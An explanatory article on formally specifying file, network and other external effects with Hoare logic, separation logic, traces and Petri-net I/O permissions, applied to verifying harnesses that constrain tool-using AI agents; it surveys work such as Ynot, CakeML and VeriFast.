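# Formal specification of external effects, such as file and network operations, for tool-using AI agents

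## What is a pre- and postcondition, and what is an external effect?

A formal specification describes, in the language of logic, what a program must do. Because it is precise, a person or a machine can prove that the program meets it, or check the program against it during a run. The most common form pairs a *precondition*, which must hold before the program starts, with a *postcondition*, which must hold when the program ends. Computer scientists developed this method in the 1960s, mainly for programs that compute something in memory, such as the factorial of a number.

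A tool-using AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. It does most of its work outside its own program, by sending emails, editing files, querying databases and running commands. Stating exactly what such an agent may do therefore requires describing its actions on the outside world as well as changes to the program's memory. The vocabulary for describing both is small and predates these agents.

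### States, commands and triples

A *state* is a snapshot of the data a program works on. In the simplest case, it is a list of variables with their values, such as x = 3 and y = 10. A *command* is a piece of program that can change the state. For example, x := x + 1 adds one to the value of x and stores the result in x. An *assertion* is a statement that is true or false of a given state, such as x = 3 or x > 0.

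Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), combined a command with two assertions. In today's notation a *Hoare triple* has the form {P} c {Q}, and it means: if P holds before the command c runs, and c terminates, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A very small triple is

{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}

This example is obviously true, but Hoare's rule for assignments gives a mechanical way to check it that also works in less obvious cases. Whatever must be true of x after the assignment must be true beforehand of the expression assigned to x. Here that expression is x + 1, so we replace x with x + 1 in the postcondition x = 4. This gives x + 1 = 4, which simplifies to the precondition x = 3.

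The same command satisfies many other triples. Replacing x = 4 with the weaker postcondition x > 0 leaves the triple true but less informative. The triple {x = n} x := x + 1 {x = n + 1} covers every starting value. Here n is a *logical variable*, a name that occurs only in the assertions and keeps one value throughout. Whoever writes the specification decides how much it should guarantee. If one command leads from P to R and a second leads from R to Q, running them in sequence leads from P to Q, so triples about the parts of a long program can be combined into a proof about the whole.

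### When the program does not end

Hoare's own worked example is division by repeated subtraction. Let x and y be whole numbers, zero or greater. The program sets r to x and q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For x = 17 and y = 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3: the remainder and the quotient. The postcondition is

r < y and x = r + y × q

The equation holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each round of the loop preserves it, because r decreases by the same amount that y × q increases. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y at that point. The precondition is "true", so the triple does not restrict the starting values.

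If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller, so the loop runs forever. The triple is still true because it expresses only *partial correctness*, which means that Q holds if the program ends. *Total correctness* also requires that the program ends, and for the division program that takes the stronger precondition y > 0. In *Separation Logic* (2002), Reynolds uses curly braces for partial correctness and square brackets for total correctness.

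A backup tool that hangs forever satisfies every partial specification of its result. Hoare pointed out that a program can also fail to finish because it exceeds the machine's number range, its storage or an operating system's time limit. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, he thought it probably better to prove only that the result is correct if the program finishes, and to let the implementation give a warning when it had to abandon a run.

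### Owning a memory cell

Most real programs use not only named variables but also *pointers*, variables that hold the address of a memory cell. Pointers are harder to reason about because two of them can hold the same address. To handle them, Reynolds divides the state into a *store*, which gives each variable its value, and a *heap*, which gives each active address its contents. Suppose that x holds the address 10 and that cell 10 contains 7. The assertion x ↦ 7, read "x points to 7", describes a heap that consists of this one cell. The command [x] := 4 replaces the 7 in the cell with 4 and leaves the address in x unchanged.

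Now leave open what cell 10 contains, and suppose that a second pointer, y, holds the address of a cell that contains 3. Is the 3 still there after [x] := 4? If y holds 42, yes: the command changes cell 10, and cell 42 is unaffected. If y also holds 10, there is only one cell, and the 3 is gone. Programmers call this situation *aliasing*. The ordinary logical "and" (∧) does nothing to exclude it, and so the following triple, in which the dash stands for any contents, is false:

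{x ↦ – ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

Separation logic is an extension of Hoare logic that repairs the triple with a new operator, written * and pronounced "and separately". P * Q is true of a heap if the heap splits into two parts with no address in common, one of which satisfies P and the other Q. With * in place of ∧, x and y cannot be aliases, and the triple is true:

{x ↦ – * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}

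This follows from the smallest useful claim about the command, {x ↦ –} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}, which mentions only the cell that changes. The *frame rule* lets us add the same assertion about separate memory to both sides. If {P} c {Q} holds, then so does {P * R} c {Q * R}, provided that c changes no variable that occurs in R. In the example, R is y ↦ 3. O'Hearn's *Separation Logic* (2019) explains that the name alludes to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of describing a change without listing everything that stays the same.

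The frame rule is sound because a triple in separation logic holds only if the command, started on a heap that satisfies the precondition P, accesses no cells except those in that heap and those it allocates itself. In Reynolds's model, a program that accesses any other cell aborts, and a single aborting run makes the triple false. An assertion such as x ↦ – in a precondition therefore describes a cell and also gives the command the right to use it, and in this sense the command *owns* the cell.

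Ownership of a memory cell cannot be duplicated. The assertion x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is false of every heap, because * requires two separate parts of the heap and one cell cannot lie in both. Repeating an assertion with ordinary "and" changes nothing. Reynolds remarked that this treatment of ownership might extend to resources other than storage, and later researchers applied it to input and output, with permissions that each allow one external action and are used up when the program performs it.

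### External effects and traces

Hoare had listed "files" and "input/output" among the areas that his rules did not cover, alongside arrays and recursion. He saw no great difficulty in adding them so long as the programming language stayed simple. (Pointers worried him more.)

An *external effect* is an interaction with something outside the state that the specification describes. Standard examples are writing a file, calling a server over a network and printing a line on a screen. Reasoning about these effects requires a record of them, usually a *trace*, which is the ordered list of external actions performed so far, with their arguments and results.

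Penninckx, Jacobs and Piessens, in *Sound, modular and compositional verification of the input/output behavior of programs* (2015), define traces for a small programming language whose external actions resemble system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Each action has arguments, which are data going out to the world, and a return value, which is data coming in. One action can thus serve as output and input at once. Take a program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result:

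v := read(); v := v + 1; print(v)

If the number is 7, then v is 8 at the end, and the trace is

⟨read() → 7, print(8) → 0⟩

where the final 0 is whatever the print action returned. The assignment in the middle contributes no entry, because it only changes memory. When two commands run in sequence, the trace of the second goes on the end of the trace of the first.

The rules for an external action allow it to return any whole number, since the program has no control over the reply. In the trace, the program supplies the 8, but the 7 comes from outside, so a general specification has to cover every number that could have appeared in its place. Penninckx and colleagues also assign traces to unfinished runs. A server that never shuts down has a trace of what it has done so far at every moment, even though it has no final state.

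### Where the outside begins

Whether an effect is external depends on how much of the system is being described, not on any physical fact about the effect. Penninckx and colleagues give the example of a process writing to a file. To the process, the write is output. But if the file system is in memory and the description also covers the kernel (the core of the operating system), the write only changes some memory, and an ordinary postcondition can describe the result. They regard the two descriptions as different points of view on the same event, with no necessary technical difference between them.

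If the files are on a disk, one can move the boundary again and treat the disk's contents as part of the state. A file write, previously an entry in a trace, then becomes a state update, and something further out, perhaps the network, becomes external. An email sent to another company is harder to include in the state because that would require a model of the other company's mail server, which nobody on the sending side has.

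The line between internal and external effects tends to fall where verification stops. If a program calls an unverified library, the basic external actions can be that library's functions. If all the libraries have been verified but the kernel has not, the basic actions are system calls. Verifying more of this code reduces what must be taken on trust but requires more modelling and proof.

### The loop of a tool-using agent

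A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a *schema* that describes the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes the cycle that follows. The application sends the model the user's message and the tool list. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the output, along with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another call. According to the documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own", and it receives only the schema and the result, not the code behind the tool.

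The *harness* is the software that receives the model's proposed calls and carries them out. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, distinguishes it from the environment, which is the task world in which the agent acts (files, browsers, shells and databases, for example), and from the platform, which is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users. Parts of the harness may belong to different parties. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and usually finishes it before the call reaches the developer's application.

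Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize report.txt in a new file. The model proposes read_file with the argument "report.txt". The harness reads the file and returns its text. The model then proposes write_file with a file name and the summary as arguments. The harness writes the file and returns "ok", and the model tells the user that the summary is ready. The trace has two entries, one for each call. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcing what agents do, defines an agent's trace as a list of tools with their arguments and results. Apart from the tool names, the agent's trace here has the same form as the trace of the program that read a number and printed it.

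The model's closing message is not an entry and is not evidence that the file exists. Anthropic's engineers similarly distinguish between a flight-booking agent's claim that it has booked a flight and the presence of a reservation in the database. Whether a specification can describe that reservation directly again depends on the boundary of the state. If the database is part of the state, a postcondition can require the reservation to be there. If not, the specification can describe only the booking call and its reply. *StateMirror* (2026), a method for catching faulty tool calls by coding agents before they run, uses a wide boundary that includes the agent's workspace and the harness context just before an action. Whether an input file exists is then a fact about the state, as the value of x was in the first triple.

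### What there is to specify

The proofs do not cover the language model itself. A triple about a harness does not predict which call the model will propose next. That call could be anything, much like a number read from the keyboard, and the harness has to behave properly whatever it is.

We can specify an agent's tool calls by restricting their arguments and order. We can also specify each tool with a tool contract, which is a precondition and a postcondition attached to that tool. *ToolGate* (2026) writes such contracts as Hoare triples. The harness is an ordinary program, so it can be specified like any other.

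A contract can even cover the request to the model, without claiming anything about the model's internals. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) treats the request as a command inside a larger program. The preconditions restrict when the program makes the request and with what inputs, and the postconditions restrict which replies it accepts, for instance only those that name a tool on the list. The paper also grades such constraints by how they are enforced. An instruction in the prompt ("use only the listed tools") reaches the model, but nothing verifies that the model follows it. A check in the program's code can reject or repair a bad reply. If the program never exposes a tool to the model, the model cannot use it.

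Lastly, a coding agent may write a script and have the harness run it, and that single call can set off hundreds of file and network operations. Unlike the model, the script is a program with commands and states, so someone can write a triple for it and try to prove the triple before the harness runs the script.

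## Why can a correct postcondition miss a printed line or a sent message?

In a conference talk in 2015, Penninckx and colleagues showed the following triple:

{true} x := 4; destroy_computer() {x > 3}

The triple is true because the first command sets x to 4, the second doesn't change x, and 4 is greater than 3. It stays true if boil_egg() replaces destroy_computer(). The computer's owner would want a specification that accepts one of these programs and rejects the other, but the state contains only x, and both programs leave x at 4.

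A postcondition can miss an external effect in three ways. The state may not include the effect. The state may include it, but the postcondition describes only the final state, so it misses a mistake whose traces the program later removes. Or the program may never end, in which case it satisfies partial correctness whatever effects it has.

### Effects outside the state

The destruction of the computer goes unnoticed because no variable describes the computer. The obvious response is to add one. Take a calculator whose screen shows one number at a time. We add a variable, screen, to the state and describe the command display(n), which replaces the number on the screen with n, by the triple

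{true} display(n) {screen = n}

Suppose the calculator has to add 2 and 2. A program that computes 4 in memory but displays 5 now fails the postcondition `screen = 4`.

### Wrong output followed by right output

A postcondition that requires only that the screen show 4 at the end also accepts `display(5); display(4)`. Penninckx and colleagues call a calculator bad if it shows a wrong result before the right one, even though the final image on the screen is correct. A sorting function may leave garbage in memory halfway through, as long as it cleans up, but a movie player has to get every frame right.

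Reversing an effect can also hide it from a postcondition. If an agent copies a customer list to a public folder and deletes the copy a minute later, the folder ends up as it was, but anyone who downloaded the list still has it.

### Programs that never end

Under partial correctness, the program "while true do display(5)" satisfies the postcondition screen = 4 because it never ends. A computation in memory that never ends gives the user no wrong answer, but a program with external effects can do damage before it hangs.

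We also can't treat every program that runs forever as faulty. Penninckx and colleagues note that a quicksort implementation should always terminate but a text editor should not, and neither should most servers.

### Recording the trace

The simplest repair is to add a variable h that holds the trace. It is *ghost state*, which means data that exists only in the specification or proof, so the running program neither stores h nor reads it. Every external action adds an entry to the end of h. The rule for sending a message m is

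{h = H} send(m) {h = H ++ [send(m)]}

Here H is a logical variable for the trace before the command, and ++ joins two lists. For brevity, trace entries include the return value only when it matters, as with read().

The rule for the calculator's screen now describes both the screen and the trace:

{h = H} display(n) {screen = n ∧ h = H ++ [display(n)]}

The programs `display(4)` and `display(5); display(4)` both leave 4 on the screen. For the shorter program, the rule gives `h = H ++ [display(4)]`. In the longer program, the first command gives `h = H ++ [display(5)]`. The rule holds for any starting trace, so applying it to the second command with `H ++ [display(5)]` in place of `H` gives `h = H ++ [display(5), display(4)]`. The postcondition `h = H ++ [display(4)]` therefore accepts the shorter program and rejects the longer one. Similarly, the postcondition `x > 3 ∧ h = H` rejects the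 program that destroys the computer, because its trace has one extra entry.

This works only if the postcondition mentions h. The triple at the start of this section does not mention h, so it is still true. Separation logic can prevent this omission by treating the trace as an owned resource, like a memory cell. If a command's precondition does not include the trace, nobody can prove a triple in which the command performs an external action.

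A trace in the postcondition does not help with programs that never end. Consider

send(secret); while true do skip

where skip does nothing. We can prove that this program satisfies the postcondition h = H, according to which it sends nothing. After the first command, h = H ++ [send(secret)]. Hoare's rule for loops allows us to conclude that whatever the loop body preserves still holds after the loop, and that the loop's test is then false. The test here is "true", so after the loop "true" would have to be false. From this contradiction every assertion follows, including h = H. The proof is correct, and the secret is out. Penninckx and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier method that constrained the list of performed actions in the postcondition.

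### Checking each action before it happens

Because the program may never reach its postcondition, the check has to come earlier. Let Allowed(H, a) be a condition that is true when the action a may follow the trace H. We put it in the precondition of every external action:

{h = H ∧ Allowed(H, a)} a {h = H ++ [a]}

To apply this rule, a proof must establish Allowed(H, a) at the point where a occurs, regardless of what the program does later. If Allowed(H, send(secret)) is false for every H, any attempted proof about the program above fails at the first command, and the endless loop that follows cannot change that.

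If the trace starts empty and the whole program has a proof, then its first action was allowed after the empty trace, its second action was allowed after a trace containing the first, and so on. Every prefix (initial part) of the trace therefore satisfies the policy, whether the run ends, is interrupted or goes on forever. This requires that performing an action whose precondition is false counts as an error that makes the triple false. Reynolds's model treats access to a memory cell that the program does not own in the same way.

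An echo server, which sends every message straight back, makes a small example:

while true do (m := recv(); send(m))

Let receiving always be allowed, and let Allowed(H, send(m)) mean that the last entry of H is recv() → m. When the program reaches send(m), it has just received m, so the condition holds. The same argument works in every iteration of the loop, and the proof doesn't need the postcondition. If a programmer adds a second send(m) to the loop body, the proof fails at the second send, because the last entry of H is then send(m).

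Many rules for tool-using agents have this form. If Allowed(H, send(m)) means that H contains fewer than three sends, the agent can send at most three emails. If it means that H contains no read of the payroll file, the agent can't send anything after reading that file.

### The order of calls and the state at the time

Buechi and Weck (1997), in *Pre- and Postcondition Specifications*, argued that pre- and postconditions are ill-suited to "grey-box" descriptions, which reveal part of what a software component does internally. They said that pre- and postconditions cannot specify the order in which a component calls other components, or the state in which it makes those calls.

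A correct postcondition can miss a printed line or a sent message if it describes only the component's own variables. Adding a trace variable lets the postcondition specify the order of calls, since [debit(), credit()] and [credit(), debit()] are different lists.

A trace does not necessarily show the state in which each call was made. Suppose that an account component subtracts 30 from a balance of 100 and notifies an observer, which may respond by asking for the balance. If the component sends the notification before the subtraction, the observer reads 100 instead of 70. In either order, the final balance is 70, and a trace that records only the component's outgoing calls is [notify()]. To distinguish the two orders, one can store the balance in the trace entry or add balance = 70 to the precondition of notify(). A precondition applies to the state at the moment of the call, which is the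 state Buechi and Weck wanted to describe.

They also complained that postconditions tend to become very big and unreadable, because a postcondition cannot contain procedure calls and has to spell out the effect of every procedure that the component calls. A trace entry is much shorter because it only names the call. That is enough for a rule about which calls happen, but explaining what a call achieved still requires the longer description.

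### Safety and liveness

Checking every action in advance can prevent forbidden actions, but it cannot make a required action happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this distinction precise. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has ended repeats its final state forever. A property is a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing", and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. The formal definitions are:

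- P is a *safety property* if every execution outside P has a finite initial part that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite initial part, whatever it contains, has some continuation that lies in P.

"Never send the secret" is a safety property, because no later action can unsend it. "Answer every message eventually" is a liveness property: however long the sender has waited, the answer could still come. Partial correctness is a safety property whose bad thing is ending in a state that violates the postcondition. Termination is a liveness property, and total correctness is the combination of the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. (Their properties are sets of single executions, so the theorem does not cover requirements that compare executions with each other,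 such as noninterference.)

If h is part of the state, the condition Allowed defines a safety property, because the first forbidden action violates it and nothing that happens later can remove that action from the trace. Conversely, for any safety property P that concerns only the program's own actions, some choice of Allowed captures P. Let Allowed(H, a) mean that the trace H ++ [a] still has a continuation in P. If every action of an execution meets this condition, then every finite prefix of the execution can be extended to an execution in P, so by the definition of safety the execution itself is in P.

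This method cannot specify liveness. The program "while true do skip" satisfies every choice of Allowed because it performs no actions. We can sometimes replace a liveness property with a safety property by setting a point by which the required action must have happened. For example, "Answer each message before receiving the next" is a safety property because two receives in a row are enough to violate it. But a server that hangs after receiving its first message also satisfies this property.

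If a program terminates, its postcondition can require that the trace contain the answer. The method of Penninckx and colleagues can likewise prove that a terminating program has performed the intended actions, but not that an endless program performs any. With such methods, it is therefore much easier to prove that an agent obeys a prohibition, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, than to prove that it will eventually finish the user's job.

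### A web server in Ynot

In *Trace-based Verification of Imperative Programs with I/O*, Malecha, Morrisett and Wisnesky (2010) applied traces to working network programs. They used Ynot, a library for writing and verifying programs inside Coq, which is software for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. In Ynot, a command's type contains its precondition and postcondition. Malecha and colleagues added a trace of network and file events. Commands own this trace in the sense of separation logic, and the compiler erases it from the executable program.

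Their introductory example is also an echo server. They define the empty trace as acceptable, and an acceptable trace stays acceptable if the server receives a string from some address and sends the same string back to that address. They then verify that a command performing one exchange keeps an acceptable trace acceptable. Another command, `forever`, repeats the exchange without end. Its postcondition includes "false", which is harmless because the program never reaches it.

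This arrangement checks the trace once per exchange, whereas an Allowed condition would check it before every action. Ynot's rule for sending allows any message at any time, and its triples express only partial correctness. A command that received one message, sent it to a thousand strangers and then hung would therefore satisfy the same specification as the real exchange. Malecha and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that "the divergent computation is a verified implementation of every specification". A stricter precondition for sending would close this gap without changing the rest of the method.

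Malecha and colleagues' main example is a web-based gradebook for a university course. Under its privacy policy, students can read their own grades but can't change any grades. Teaching assistants can read and change the grades in their own section, and professors can read and change everyone's. All three groups can ask for averages. The specification is a mathematical function that takes a request and the current grades and returns a response and the new grades. It first checks the request against the privacy policy and returns an error if the policy forbids it. Malecha and colleagues proved that the program, which uses pointers and a small database, gives exactly the same responses as this function.

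A separate specification describes the traces of the surrounding server. If the server recognizes a request, it returns the gradebook's response. Otherwise, it returns an error message.

The gradebook application has 119 lines of program code, 231 lines of specification and 564 lines of proof. Coq took 32 seconds to find and check the proofs. For the whole system, including the database, the server and a parser for web requests, Malecha and colleagues count about 800 lines of code and 2,000 lines of specification and proof. Their network model leaves out timeouts and retries, so properties that depend on these are difficult or impossible to state.

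### Command-line programs in CakeML

Another way to deal with endless programs is to require programs to end. *Verified Characteristic Formulae for CakeML* (Guéneau, Myreen and colleagues, 2017) does this for CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. It uses a *characteristic formula*, a logical formula computed from a program's text. Proving the formula for a given precondition and postcondition proves the corresponding triple. These triples express total correctness, meaning that the program must end whenever the precondition holds, so the program that sends a secret and then loops forever satisfies none of them unless the precondition can never be met.

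CakeML programs reach the outside world through calls to named *ports*, such as one for printing. The language's formal definition includes a list of all these calls, with the bytes sent and received, and a model of how the outside world responds. Before each call, the proof must show that the model accepts the call in its current state. This requirement works much like an Allowed condition.

Guéneau and colleagues verified a version of cat, the Unix program that prints the contents of files one after another. The precondition requires that every file exists, that every file name is shorter than 256 characters and contains no null byte, and that fewer than 255 files are open. The postcondition guarantees that the files are unchanged and that the program has added their contents, in order, to the text already printed. It describes printed text as part of the state and does not mention the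 list of calls. Omitting the calls loses little for printed text, because new text is only added at the end, so a wrong line stays visible.

Files are different, because a program can overwrite them. A postcondition that describes only a file's final contents accepts a program that writes the wrong text and then replaces it, just as the postcondition about the calculator's screen did. The file model of 2017 was read-only. *Program Verification in the Presence of I/O* (Férée, Åman Pohjola and colleagues, 2018) added support for writing, and it verified versions of sort, grep, diff and patch as well as cat. Its main theorem about diff, which lists the differences between two files, covers what the program prints, including its error messages, and assumes that no other program is writing to the same files.

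Requiring termination also excludes programs that should run forever. The Unix program yes, for example, prints the letter y without end. *Characteristic Formulae for Non-Terminating CakeML Programs* (Åman Pohjola, Rostedt and Myreen, 2019) notes that few Hoare logics can even state that yes never terminates and produces an endless stream of y's. The endless output is a liveness property. The paper extends the CakeML logic to prove such properties, which requires additional proof rules.

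### One predicate for every library

The condition Allowed(H, a) must be defined for every action that any part of the program can perform. Suppose the calculator starts using a library that writes each result to a log file. The postcondition h = H ++ [display(4)] is now false, even though the screen shows the right result, because the trace also contains the log write. The old definition of Allowed does not mention logging. If it forbids actions it does not list, the proof breaks whenever a new library performs one, but if it permits them, it also permits a library to call destroy_computer().

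Ynot lets a new library introduce new kinds of events without changing the existing definition of an event, but this leaves open how an older predicate should treat them. Penninckx and colleagues note that a library's programmer typically does not consider every other library that might exist, and they want specifications to have the same independence. They describe the verification of an email client from the Verisoft project, which allowed screen output only at certain points in the program's main loop. They found this elegant but saw no way to scale it up, because programs of reasonable size use libraries that perform input and output themselves.

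CakeML reduces the problem by dividing the ports into groups. A proof about code that only prints makes no assumptions about the ports for reading, not even that they exist. But each group records only its own calls, so a specification that fixes an order between two ports has to put them in the same group. Penninckx and colleagues give an example where this is awkward. One team writes the operation that puts up a shield, another writes the operation that starts an explosion, and the shield has to come first. Their own method replaces the global predicate with a separate permission for each action, and a diagram called a Petri net fixes the order.

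## How can a precondition grant permission for input and output?

Penninckx and colleagues treat external actions the way separation logic treats memory cells, by requiring the program to own the right to each one. Their precondition contains an I/O permission for each action the program may perform, and performing the action uses up the permission. If the precondition contains no permission for destroy_computer(), nobody can prove the triple for a program that calls it, so the specification doesn't need a separate rule forbidding the call.

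### Places and the token

Suppose that a program may beep twice and then turn on a laser, but must not turn on the laser any earlier. Penninckx and colleagues draw this as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which actions connect *places*:

T1 → beep → T2 → beep → T3 → laser_on → T4

A *token* marks the place that the program has reached. An action can happen only when the token is at the place before it, and it moves the token to the place after it. As an assertion, the same diagram with the token at T1 is

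token(T1) * beep(T1, _, T2) * beep(T2, _, T3) * laser_on(T3, _, T4)

The last three parts are I/O permissions. Each includes the place where its action starts and the place where it ends. Any argument to the action comes right after the starting place. The underscore stands for the action's return value, which doesn't matter here. For example, write(T1, 'a', _, T2) is permission to write the letter a when the token is at T1, and doing so moves the token to T2. Places and tokens are ghost state, so they don't exist in the running program.

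One proof rule covers every basic external action. For an action called bio with the argument e, it is

{token(T1) * bio(T1, e, R, T2)} v := bio(e) {token(T2) * (v = R)}

The precondition requires a permission and a token at the place where the permission starts. Both are gone from the postcondition, which has a token at T2 instead. The variable v now holds the return value R. The frame rule carries all the other permissions along unchanged. For the laser program, this gives:

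- After the first beep: token(T2) * beep(T2, _, T3) * laser_on(T3, _, T4)
- After the second beep: token(T3) * laser_on(T3, _, T4)
- After laser_on: token(T4)

A program that starts with laser_on() has no proof, because the rule requires a token at T3 and the only token is at T1. A program that beeps a third time has no proof either, because no permission is left for that beep.

### Why the behaviour stands in the precondition

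Here the precondition contains most of the description of what the program does, which readers of ordinary Hoare triples expect to find in the postcondition. The postcondition of the laser program is only token(T4). As with the condition Allowed, the reason is that an endless program never reaches its postcondition, whereas a permission restricts it from its first action.

The postcondition still matters for programs that end. The token can reach T4 only through both beeps and the laser, so a program that ends with token(T4) has performed all three actions. If we replace the postcondition with "true", the program may stop after one beep or do nothing, because the logic lets a proof discard leftover permissions. A specification can therefore either require a terminating program to perform the actions or only permit it to do so.

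### Output that depends on input

Penninckx and colleagues also specify a program that reads a number and prints its successor, but only if the number is greater than ten:

{token(T1) * read(T1, X, T2) * (if X ≤ 10 then T3 = T2 else write(T2, X + 1, _, T3))}

v := read(); if v > 10 then write(v + 1) else skip

{token(T3)}

The logical variable X stands for the number that the program is going to read. The program itself cannot use X, and it learns the number only when read() returns. The proof goes as follows:

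1. At the start, the token is at T1. The only permission that starts there is the one for reading.
2. After v := read(), the token is at T2, the permission to read is gone, and v = X.
3. If v > 10, then X > 10, so the conditional part of the precondition amounts to write(T2, X + 1, _, T3). The program writes v + 1, which equals X + 1, and the token moves to T3.
4. If v ≤ 10, the conditional part amounts to T3 = T2. There is no permission to write, but none is needed, because the token at T2 is already at T3.

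So the program prints 13 after reading 12 and prints nothing after reading 7. If the programmer had typed v ≥ 10 by mistake, the proof would fail because the program would try to write 11 without permission after reading 10.

The harness of an AI agent can have a specification of the same form. Suppose the harness asks a language model where to save a summary, and the only acceptable answer is summary.txt:

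token(T1) * ask_model(T1, Name, T2) * (if Name = "summary.txt" then write_file(T2, Name, _, T3) else T3 = T2)

The model's reply, Name, replaces X. The proof has to cover every possible reply, but the harness has permission to write only if the reply is summary.txt.

### Choice and free order

Two permissions that start at the same place express a choice. With the precondition

token(T1) * write(T1, 'a', _, T2) * write(T1, 'b', _, T2)

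the program may write a or b. It cannot write both, since the token has left T1 after the first letter. To make an action optional, the author adds no_op(T1, T2), a dummy permission that moves the token without any external action. The number of alternatives can be infinite. Penninckx and colleagues have an operator that joins one permission for each whole number, and with it they specify a program that may print any number greater than 20.

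Sometimes the order of actions doesn't matter, and the specification should then leave it open. The permission split(T1, A1, B1) replaces a token at T1 with one token at A1 and another at B1. Conversely, join(A3, B3, T2) replaces tokens at A3 and B3 with one at T2. Neither performs an external action. Consider

token(T1) * split(T1, A1, B1)
* beep(A1, _, A2) * write(A2, 'a', _, A3)
* write(B1, 'b', _, B2) * write(B2, 'c', _, B3)
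* join(A3, B3, T2)

The beep must come before the a, and the b must come before the c. The program may otherwise interleave the two branches in any order. For instance, it may write b, beep, write c and write a. It may not start by writing b and then a, because the beep has not yet moved a token to A2. Without split and join, the author would have to spell out all six permitted orders.

This helps specify programs such as cat, which should be free to start printing before reading the whole file and to read any number of characters at a time. Penninckx and colleagues therefore put the reading on one branch and the writing on the other, and use the same logical variable for the text on both. This specification also permits cat to print a character before reading it, but no program can exploit that because it would have to know the character in advance.

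### Building larger actions from smaller ones

Unlike Allowed, permissions need no single definition that covers every library, because an author can define a new action in terms of existing ones. For the calculator whose library also logs each result, we can define

show(T1, n, T3) = ∃T2. display(T1, n, _, T2) * log(T2, n, _, T3)

and give the calculator the precondition token(T1) * show(T1, 4, T2). The calculator's specification no longer mentions the log. If the library later stops logging, only the definition of show and the library's own proof change.

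Definitions can also refer to themselves. To specify a program that reads a file to its end, Penninckx and colleagues define an action called `reads`, which contains one permission to read a byte. If the result is negative, which signals the end of the file, `reads` contains nothing more. Otherwise, it contains another `reads`. The number of permissions therefore depends on the length of the file, and the program never has permission to read past the end.

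The two independent teams each specify their own operation, the shield or the explosion, for arbitrary places. Whoever combines the operations writes `shield(T1, _, T2) * explode(T2, _, T3)`, and the shared place `T2` ensures that the shield comes first.

### Predictions about the outside world

The permission read(T1, X, T2) covers any value the program might read. An author can instead write read(T1, 'x', T2) to predict that the program will read the letter x. This prediction restricts the environment, not the program. If the environment returns a different letter, the program may then perform any action without violating its specification.

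Predictions about input can simplify a specification. Penninckx, Timany and Jacobs (2019), in *Specifying I/O using Abstract Nested Hoare Triples in Separation Logic*, specify a function that reads a lowercase letter and prints the capital. Their precondition assumes that the character lies between a and z, so the function needs no code for other characters. But if a user types 7, the proof guarantees nothing about what happens next. Such a prediction would be dangerous for an agent to make about a web page or an incoming email, because a stranger who writes the text can make the prediction false.

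The rule about failed predictions is needed even when the author intends no prediction. An assertion with a variable describes many Petri nets, each with a particular value in place of the variable. In *Igloo*, Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues (2020) explain this with a program that receives a number and sends its double. One net contains permissions to receive 12 and send 24, and another contains permissions to receive 19 and send 38. A trace is permitted only if every net that satisfies the precondition permits it. If 12 arrives, the prediction in the net for 19 has failed, so that net now permits everything, while the net for 12 permits the program to send only 24. Together, they permit only the correct reply. If a failed prediction permitted nothing, the nets for 12 and 19 would each rule out the other's input, and only the empty trace would be permitted.

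read(T1, 2, T2) * read(T1, 3, T2) predicts that the same read will return both 2 and 3, rather than allowing the program to read either one. At least one prediction fails whatever number the program reads, so the program may do anything after the read.

### Programs that run forever

To specify a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, Penninckx and colleagues define

inf_print(T1, X) = ∃T2. print(T1, X, _, T2) * inf_print(T2, X + 1)

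and start it with X = 1. This equation has more than one solution. Under the usual reading of recursive definitions, the *least fixpoint*, inf_print holds only if one can build it up in finitely many steps. There is no finite case to start from, so inf_print would be false everywhere. A triple with a false precondition is true of every program, and the specification would be worthless. Penninckx and colleagues therefore take the *greatest fixpoint*, the most generous solution of the equation. It is satisfied by an infinite chain of print permissions, which is what the endless program needs.

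Their soundness theorem states that every triple derived with the proof rules is true. In this logic, a true triple {P} c {Q} has two consequences for any run of c that starts in a state satisfying P:

- At every moment of the run, the trace so far is one that the permissions in P allow.
- If the run ends and no prediction has failed, then Q holds at the end.

The theorem therefore covers runs that never end or are interrupted, but it does not establish liveness, because a program that loops forever and prints nothing also satisfies the specification with inf_print.

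### Five small programs

Penninckx and colleagues checked their examples with VeriFast, a verification tool for C and Java. A programmer adds specifications and proof hints to the source code as annotations, and VeriFast checks every function against its specification.

| Program | Checking time | Code (lines) | Annotations (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tee | 192 ms | 24 | 54 |
| Printing the files on a list | 101 ms | 20 | 90 |
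| Matching brackets | 96 ms | 4 | 20 |
| Turing machine | 103 ms | 7 | 58 |
| Template method | 60 ms | 39 | 77 |

Tee copies its input to both standard output and standard error, the streams that Unix programs normally use for results and error messages. Its specification permits a reading buffer of any size, and the verified program reads two characters at a time. The program in the second row opens a file containing a list of file names and prints the contents of every file on the list. Because the list is itself input, the files to be opened aren't known in advance, and the permissions to open them depend on what the program reads. An agent that follows a list of links would need permissions of this kind.

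The specification for matching brackets permits any properly nested string of brackets, and the four-line program prints "()", the shortest nonempty one. The Turing machine example permits the actions of an arbitrary Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Penninckx and colleagues include it only to show how much a specification can express. The template method example applies the same style of specification to changes in memory.

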